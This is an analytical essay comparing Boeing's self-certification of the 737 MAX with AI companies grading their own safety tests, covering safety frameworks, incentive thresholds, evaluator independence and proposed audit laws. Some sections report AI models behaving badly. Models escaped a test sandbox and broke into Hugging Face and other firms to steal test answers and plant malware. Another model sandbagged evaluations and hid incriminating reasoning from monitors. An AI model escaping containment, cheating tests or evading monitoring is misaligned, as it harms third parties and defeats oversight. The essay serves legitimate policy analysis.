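Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. It also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and treating MCAS as a new function threatened that goal. For the blocking threshold, r included the cost of any delay and the sales Boeing might lose if the MAX required more training.

Managers kept a conference-room clock that counted down to major milestones. The program's former general manager called it an "excitement generator" and said the work still had to be thorough. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one set of tests on the plane's electronics to save money. The next year an engineer proposed adding a second, computer-based measure of airspeed, as on Boeing's 787. Managers refused because of the cost and because the change might have led to simulator training.

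Only the 2013 plan for describing MCAS directly links cost to what Boeing told the FAA. The records don't show why each representative kept quiet on the other occasions. They may have feared for their careers, trusted their colleagues to fix the problem, or thought reporting it was someone else's job.

### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, at the height of work to certify the MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

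People who feel pressured may be more likely to answer such a survey, or they may be afraid to answer honestly, so the true share could be lower or higher. Feeling pressure is also different from giving in to it, and the survey doesn't show that anyone approved an unsafe design. The 29% figure still matters because if many representatives are afraid to report pressure, a small number of complaints is weak evidence that there is little of it.

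The FAA's own staff also described pressure from industry. In a draft survey from February 2020, 56% of respondents in its aircraft certification service said there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it affected safety. FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, for example about lightning protection on the 787. Being paid by the government therefore did not free FAA employees from pressure to please Boeing, although Boeing had less direct control over their careers.

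### Protecting the representatives

An attempt to make the representatives more independent began before the crashes. In a settlement with the FAA that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million, and the two people in charge of its representatives had to stop advocating for the company. The survey that found 39% under pressure came later that year.

After the crashes, Boeing opened a confidential reporting portal in 2019. In 2021 it separated the management of representatives from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave the representatives an ombudsperson, a neutral person they could consult about problems at work. In 2020 Congress passed a certification law that gave the FAA more say over who becomes a representative, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and ordered an outside review of Boeing's system.

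The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed in February 2024, draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel found that the reorganization had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish representatives by influencing their salaries or how early they were furloughed (temporarily laid off). Some representatives said their bosses had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns.

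Some engineers hardly dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Their company supervisors also took part in the annual audit of their work for the FAA. Many employees doubted that the reporting portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their own manager. In some cases, a manager who decided employees' pay and promotions could also investigate a safety report from the same chain of command.

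The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its measures were working, but Boeing provided none. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary material out of the published review, so outsiders can't tell whether representatives feel less pressure than in 2016. The panel also heard of cases in which FAA managers, without consulting the representatives or the FAA's own oversight team, had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), but this does not show that the recommendations work.

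Other evidence suggests Boeing's influence extended beyond its own employees. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. The FAA also fined Boeing in 2025 for interfering with the independence of safety officials, according to NTB's *Boeing har betalt 3,1 millioner dollar i bot til FAA for grove*.

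### Taking back the certificates

The FAA's strongest response was to take back some of the work. In 2019 it began issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternating weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the two made similar findings. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new MAXs and 787s, citing eight months of data on production quality (FAA, 2026).

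Alternating weeks made the comparison useful because the planes finished in one week should have been much like those finished in the next. If Boeing's representatives were lenient, they should have found fewer problems than the government inspectors did. But the representatives knew that the FAA was comparing results, and Boeing wanted its authority back, so they had good reason to be strict during the trial. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how they will behave now that the trial is over. The FAA could find out by taking back occasional weeks without warning.

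Having a government inspector at the end of the production line doesn't guarantee that defects are caught either. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight, although the FAA had been issuing the certificates for new MAXs since 2019. This supports the FAA's argument that its inspectors are more useful earlier in production, when they can see defects before other parts cover them. But a later inspector general's audit found weaknesses in how the FAA identified and resolved production issues, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

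Airworthiness certificates also have little to do with what went wrong with MCAS. They confirm that a plane matches its approved design and is safe to operate, but the flaw was in the approved design itself. A better test of the repairs to oversight is how the FAA now handles new designs. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (how pilots interact with the aircraft), the kind of work it should have kept for itself on the original MAX. The review took almost a decade, but closer oversight was not the only reason, since the FAA also required design changes and more testing.

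### The safety record

Defenders of delegation can point to a large improvement in safety. In August 2018 the FAA said that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death. Delegation in some form is more than 50 years old, so it did not prevent this improvement, and it may have helped by freeing FAA staff to focus on the greatest risks.

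But these figures cover only US aviation, so they exclude both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. An acting head of the FAA was still citing "one fatality in 10 years" in May 2019, two months after the second crash. Airlines also fly planes for decades, so most of those in service in the 2010s were designed before Boeing's current delegation program began in 2009. The FAA grounded two models developed under that program, the 787 and the MAX. The committee argued that the good record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

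These totals don't show how much of the improvement came from delegation and how much from crash investigators, liability or other regulators. A comparison with countries that do not delegate would help, but regulators around the world delegate too. Individual cases do show how the outside checks work. After batteries on two 787s caught fire in 2013, investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had ignored the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

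Liability and lost sales give Boeing far more reason to prevent a crash than Meta has to stop a scam. The MAX was still out of service 18 months after the second crash. Fines add little to this incentive. Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, reported a fine for violations, some tied to the 2024 panel accident. Corry (2026), in *Boeing pays $3.1m FAA fine over safety violations*, reported that it was the maximum the law allowed. At its 2018 rate of gross profit, Boeing would have earned that amount in less than an hour and a half.

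Even the prospect of a very large loss does little to prevent an accident that managers think is unlikely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react in time if MCAS failed, and the representatives who knew of evidence against this worked for Boeing. Investigators and foreign regulators, who did not depend on Boeing for their jobs, stepped in only after people had died.

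## AI companies testing the safety of their own models

Boeing can't deliver a new type of aircraft until the FAA approves its design, but AI companies write most of their own safety rules, run the tests and decide whether the results are good enough to release a model. A company's rules are in its safety framework, a published policy that specifies which test results require it to strengthen safeguards or hold a model back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar ones.

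California and New York now require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union has similar rules. But the companies still choose most of what goes into their frameworks and check their own compliance, Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, an AI watchdog.

### From a danger level to a release

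OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangers that the company has chosen to track: help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only abilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI deals with smaller harms under other policies. Each danger has a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model is High in hacking if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Words such as "many" and "reasonably" leave room for argument about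 whether a model has reached a level.

Staff then decide whether a model needs a safety evaluation, which tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies or checks whether the model's safeguards hold. OpenAI always tests a major new model before releasing it, but tests an update only if the update could plausibly reach a danger level that existing safeguards don't cover. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, settles unclear cases.

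Nobody can safely let a model attack a real power grid, so company staff choose substitute tests, most of them automated. For biological weapons, the tests include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Laboratory trials and tests by outside experts can provide stronger evidence, but they take longer, and the staff decide whether to request them.

The company must next decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. A model may refuse a dangerous task it could do, or fail because it lacks the right tools. OpenAI says it tests a version that hardly ever refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software, and still treats the result as a minimum. Less effort can hide a dangerous ability without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose a model completes a hacking task on 10% of its attempts. It will probably fail a test that allows one attempt,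 but over ten independent attempts it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and a real attacker can keep trying. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low, according to its framework's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

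OpenAI sets a threshold for each automated test in advance, but a model that scores above it isn't automatically rated High or Critical. OpenAI also uses "holistic judgment", which includes how reliable it thinks the test was. This is sensible when a test is flawed, but it also lets the company discount an inconvenient score.

If the group decides that a model has reached a danger level, staff list the ways the model could cause harm and report how well the safeguards block each one. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

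OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether the report is good enough and what to do about the model. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that rival companies' models already pose, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must also approve it.

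Both companies also decide what outsiders see. OpenAI publishes test results and its reasons for major releases but can redact them to protect trade secrets or safety. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, also with redactions. It has to get an outside review only if it concludes that a model can largely automate AI research and its leaders or the trust also judge that the redactions hide something important. The trust can request a review at other times.

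A government inspector would also need much of this discretion, because the tests are too crude to decide the matter alone. But small errors in the same direction compound. If staff took a slightly hopeful view at five of these steps, and each lowered the apparent risk by 30%, the final estimate would be about a sixth of the true risk, although no single judgment looked unreasonable.

### How much risk a company would accept

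The formula for the blocking threshold, (r + B) / (L + B), also applies to AI companies. The threshold is the risk of disaster above which a company should hold a model back. Here r is what a delay costs the company, L is what the company loses in a disaster, and B is the extra cost of holding back a safe model. If we assume for simplicity that B is zero, the threshold is r / L.

In this invented example, a delay would cost the company $2 billion, and a disaster would do $5,000 billion of harm in total. The company can lose at most $100 billion, because that is all it has.

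| Losses counted | Amount | Hold the model back above a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own | $100 billion | 2% |
| Everyone's | $5,000 billion | 0.04% |

Bankruptcy limits the owners' losses to what the company is worth. If a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in harm, its expected loss is $1 billion, while the total expected harm is $50 billion. Releasing the model is therefore cheaper for the company than a delay that costs $2 billion.

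A richer company has more to lose, so the gap is smaller, but it doesn't close. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. With that much at stake, the company's threshold would be about 0.27%, almost seven times the threshold that counts everyone's losses. Raising fines beyond what the company could pay wouldn't help either. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 1/2,000 of the cost of the delay in the example.

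The example assumes that a delay removes the risk completely. If it removes only half, both thresholds double, to 4% and 0.08%. If it removes all the risk but also costs customers $8 billion, the threshold that counts everyone's losses rises to 0.2%, a tenth of the company's 2%. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, waiting may prevent very little harm. Executives may also consider more than the company's money, since they would presumably want to avoid a catastrophe even if it cost the company nothing.

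### Less time and looser rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers less than a week for safety checks on an upcoming major model, which was less time than they had for earlier releases. Its sources also said that OpenAI ran many tests on earlier versions of its models, not the versions it released. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Automated tests can make checks faster without making them worse, and OpenAI says it needs them because it now releases models more often. But automation doesn't ensure that the version tested is the one customers get.

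OpenAI revised its framework the same month. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a high-risk one with suitable safeguards. If the safeguards work, the remaining risk may be no greater than before, so the safety of the new policy depends largely on how well OpenAI judges them.

OpenAI also allowed itself to weaken its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking the ability to persuade or manipulate people as a severe danger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025)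 says the company will instead handle that risk through its rules for models and users.

Anthropic first put a stricter set of safeguards into effect in May 2025. That same month, it changed its rules so that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic called the change minor.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy went much further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under the old policy Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not keep the risk at an acceptable level. The new policy has some firm commitments, public goals, and recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

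One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that the world might end up less safe if one company paused while less careful ones went ahead. It also said that governments had done less than it hoped, and that some of the security it had planned might be impossible without their help. The danger levels had also turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and newer models were available by the time such trials finished.

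Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote one of Anthropic's risk reports, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding them could have forced a very costly slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. His account comes closest to direct evidence that evaluators feel pressure from what a finding would cost their company, although he was also defending a change of policy.

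Credit rating agencies faced the same pressure and were slower to downgrade a company when the downgrade would cost it more. If Karnofsky is right, a less demanding rule might produce more honest test results, because a bad result would do the company less harm. But an honest result is less useful if the company can go ahead anyway.

The legal requirements may not stop companies from loosening their policies. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with California's law, and Gallagher says it is much thinner than the main policy and sets no binding safeguards for its risk levels. Anthropic says it wants its main policy to focus on the worst risks rather than cover every legal duty. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says the Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires and may define catastrophic risk differently.

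### Disputes over compliance

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its safety framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against a model acting against its developers' intentions, at least when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards and breaking California's law. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also act on their own for long periods.

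The framework partly supports this reading, because its description of the risk mentions long periods of independent action. But the list of required safeguards next to that description does not include that condition. Gallagher adds that OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for this ability, so the lack of a test helped the company avoid the requirement. In OpenAI's favor, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company treated the model as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

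Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In the same month, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, the company said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that its existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further safety tests had confirmed the release was safe. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but has no proof.

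xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. It included an unusually clear rule, which was not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. In Gujarat, many readings just below the legal limit suggested that auditors were making them up, but a single score near a limit may be a coincidence.

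All these cases come from an organization that looks for violations, so they don't show how often companies follow their rules. In each dispute, the model was already available and no independent body was responsible for settling the question before release, which shows that the company usually has the final say.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A more serious dispute followed in July 2026. Two OpenAI models, one already on sale and one unreleased, used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking.

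Several AI safety experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had said it would halt development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. But one of them told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, that the definition left room for doubt. For instance, the models might have needed to find more severe flaws to meet the requirement of "all severity levels". OpenAI did not say whether the models met the standard, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

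On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in another model, Astra. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it two days later. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) described Astra as the first model the company had rated Critical, which implies that it did not give the models in the break-in that rating.

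In the meantime, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the break-in and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the stronger security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research. New monitoring also used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

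These steps were burdensome, and OpenAI took some of them before it was sure about Astra. But it formally rated Astra Critical in the same announcement in which it declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The requirement to halt development therefore never applied to a model that OpenAI had formally rated Critical and still considered unsafe. In 2025 the company had also expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still in progress, and two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition.

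### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Neither depended on the other for income, and each might have gained from finding faults in a rival's product. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies switched off some external safeguards to run the tests.

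OpenAI's results didn't consistently favor its own models. Claude did best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. It did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions meant to catch models making up facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts.

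Anthropic found o3 the most robust of the OpenAI models it tested, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither company found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI said the o3 result matched its own findings and that Anthropic had mostly identified weaknesses OpenAI was already working on.

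That is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's own tests, but the exchange was a poor substitute for backchecks like those in Gujarat. To find false passes, a second team would have to repeat the tests that a company used to approve a model and compare the results. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly applied their own tests to models that were already on sale, so no release depended on the outcome.

The exchange also showed how much a score can depend on who designed the test. For one of OpenAI's tests, people had searched for prompts that worked against particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then gave Claude the same prompts. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude's good score was to be expected, since nobody had looked for Claude's weak points. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected for the grading software's mistakes.

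### Unfavorable findings and costly delays

Companies do not always soften their results, as OpenAI's findings on Astra show. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without getting caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra behaved worse overall, and rated it safer than the previous model. But the evasion result casts doubt on safety evaluations themselves, since a model that can hide an ability may pass a test it should fail.

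Other results in the Astra documents are more favorable. In one test based on the break-in, the previous model tried in 56% of trials to attack nearby computer systems instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this and later corrections in a public change log. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but customers could already use the model by then.

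Anthropic has also published unfavorable information about itself. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its records and found that its own models had hacked three other companies months earlier, because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. The models took data from one company and left malicious software at another. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that nobody detected two of these incidents when they happened and that no independent institution would have discovered them if Anthropic had kept quiet.

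This makes Anthropic's disclosure better evidence of candor than OpenAI's, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity in OpenAI's case and might have made it public. It is also evidence that Anthropic's monitoring was poor. Freedman runs an organization promoting a bill on outside verification, so he and Hadfield have a reason to emphasize failures, but their account of what happened comes from the companies' own disclosures.

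Anthropic has also published risk reports before its policy required them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, written by company staff (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released it with an internal review and one by METR, an outside evaluator. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the company's danger levels, but admitted that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's risks anyway.

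Anthropic says that it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a danger level, and that their cost was reasonable. In the formula, caution costs little when r is small, so these decisions are weak evidence of what the company would do if caution became expensive.

A better test came in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software.

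Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos for about two months. On June 9 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The July version of its policy has no separate danger level for hacking, so Anthropic may have held Mythos back without a rule that forced it to. That counts against the view that companies do only what their rules require, but it also means the public was relying on the judgment of a few executives.

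### Revenue and detection

No study seems to have measured how revenue affects detection at AI companies. Karnofsky described pressure, and critics have collected disputed releases, but neither shows how often a company would have reached a different conclusion if a delay had cost it less. The companies' unfavorable disclosures don't show this either, because outsiders can't count the findings the companies kept private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public reports rarely reveal whether a developer softened or withheld negative results.

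The studies of credit ratings and pollution audits could compare hundreds of bonds or plants under different payment arrangements, but an AI company releases only a few major models a year, each different from the last, and always pays for its own tests. However, a company has more to lose by delaying a release when a rival has just released a better model. Researchers could check whether it then tests for less time or more often decides that a model falls just short of a danger level.

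They would also need to know which of those decisions were wrong. An independent team could repeat a random sample of a company's tests on the same version of the model, trying at least as hard to draw out its abilities. If the company's mistakes mostly made models look safer than they were, and did so more often when a delay would have cost more, that would be good evidence that revenue was affecting the results.

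## Who chooses and pays outside evaluators of AI models

Outside evaluators already test some AI models before release, so they could repeat a company's own tests to check for false passes. But the company decides which evaluators to admit, how much time they get and what they can see. An evaluator that gives a harsh verdict risks losing access to the next model, even if the company never paid it.

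### Testing by invitation

The private evaluators are small and tend to specialize. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, METR tests whether models can do AI research on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute was larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had much less. Both government bodies have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

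Private evaluators generally get their money from a mix of philanthropy and payments by AI companies. For an evaluator, r in the blocking threshold is the fee plus the value of access to the developer's future models. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from developers needs their permission to study unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues think this may discourage evaluators from reporting findings that would jeopardize their access. This incentive doesn't prove that any evaluator has been lenient, but outsiders would have trouble spotting leniency because developers and evaluators usually keep their contracts confidential.

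These contracts determine what the evaluator can test, see and publish. Most evaluators can only send prompts to the model and read its answers. They seldom get the model more than a few weeks before launch, and often have only days to test it. Sometimes the developer changes the model during the test, which can invalidate earlier results. Developers also sometimes set what Brundage and colleagues call "crushingly low" limits on use. A low limit can produce a false pass even if nobody pressures the evaluator, because a model that fails a task three times might succeed within 50 attempts.

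Developers also control much of what the public learns. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers. METR has sometimes had better terms. In one review, it read the unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. For METR's analysis of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI privately told METR how capable it expected future models to be, so the analysis relied partly on the company's word.

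In December 2025, METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity group) and six other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. If they all insisted on the same terms for access and publication, developers would gain less by choosing the most accommodating evaluator. But where outside testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse all of them.

### The developers' position

The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessments but says they "do not replace" a company's internal safety work. It wants developers to bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and to give them only the information they need. It argues that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside organizations can do rigorous work securely. A leak could be dangerous if an evaluator has a model without its usual safeguards.

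These are good reasons to set standards for evaluators and restrict how they handle secrets, but not to let the company under evaluation choose among the qualified ones. The Forum also says that a company's own staff can do some open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the teams that did the original tests, which leaves the conflict of interest in place.

The Forum endorses repeating a company's tests, especially when a model scores just below a danger level. A biased company would be most likely to skew those results. But a faithful repeat needs nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and even then a model's answers vary. If a company reports that its model completed 46 of 100 tasks, just under a limit of 50, and a second team gets 53, chance could easily explain the gap. Many gaps in the same direction would be much harder to attribute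 to chance, so rechecks are most useful if somebody does them regularly and publishes the combined results.

### Laws that leave the choice to the developer

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to undergo independent outside evaluations, including after a model goes on sale. According to Brundage and colleagues, signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies following the code comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026. The requirement also depends on whether a company can find a qualified assessor. Few are available, so an honest company could struggle to find one, and a reluctant company could use the shortage as an excuse.

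In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

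The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced on July 23, would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September.

The table compares these two approaches with others that researchers and officials have proposed or tried.

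| | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who rechecks the work | What a false pass costs the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | The developer | The developer | The audit rules name nobody | The audit rules set no penalty |
| FRONTIER Act's IVOs | The developer, from a licensed group | The developer | The Commerce Department can order another assessment | Possibly its license, but rarely damages |
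| Auditing scheme of Brundage and colleagues | The developer, under terms meant to limit shopping | Undecided | An "auditor of auditors" | Possibly its accreditation |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Evaluators rotate, but the plan sets no routine recheck | The plan sets no penalty |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer | The insurer pays claims from its own money |
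| Government testing | The government | Mostly taxpayers | No fixed arrangement | Mainly political blame |

The Illinois entries come from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* that predates final passage. It bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same two rules for its annual compliance audits. These rules prevent an obvious bribe, but they don't stop the auditor from hoping to be hired for next year's audit.

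Under the Illinois bill, auditors would mainly check whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company with lax rules could therefore pass an honest audit. The bill's text also guarantees the state access only to a version of the auditor's report redacted by the developer.

### How a licensed verifier would work

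An IVO would judge whether the company's safety rules are good enough and whether the company follows them. The FRONTIER Act requires this of developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Smaller developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, would need only a yearly compliance audit.

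The developer must let its IVO see unredacted records and interview staff. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold an unfavorable one. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough. If the IVO later learns that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model's development or use.

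Developers would not need the IVO's approval before each release. This partly answers the objection that outside checks cause costly delays, but millions of people could be using a model before the next report. Developers have still complained about the burden. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft.

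The standard is hard to apply consistently. An IVO must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Two honest IVOs might agree on every test result and still disagree about how much the benefits are worth, so a lenient verdict would be hard to prove wrong. In Gujarat, by contrast, a second team could measure the soot from the same chimney.

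### Shopping among verifiers

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually select and pay the organizations that certify them, as borrowers have long done with credit rating agencies. Borrowers can also collect several ratings and use the best one. A developer that could do the same with verifiers' verdicts might get a false pass even if every verifier was honest.

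The FRONTIER Act makes that harder, because the government gets the report at the same time as the developer. But a developer can still learn which IVOs are lenient and hire one from the start. The problem may be worse than in credit ratings, because only a few companies are likely to be large enough to need an IVO. An IVO that angers one client could therefore lose a large share of its income.

The threat of losing its license, which supporters can cite in reply, deters an IVO from leniency only if the loss is likely enough. Suppose an IVO's license is worth $200 million and one client is worth $20 million to it. Cheating for that client is profitable unless the chance of losing the license is above 10%. If only a disaster would expose the false pass, and one false pass in a thousand leads to a disaster, the expected penalty is $200,000. To make cheating unprofitable, the government would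 have to catch more than one false pass in ten before anything went wrong.

The bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But it sets no minimum number of these checks and does not require a different IVO to do them, so an IVO could recheck its own work, which it has an incentive to confirm.

An IVO loses its license if the models it has approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rewards IVOs for reporting problems. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which could bury the serious ones.

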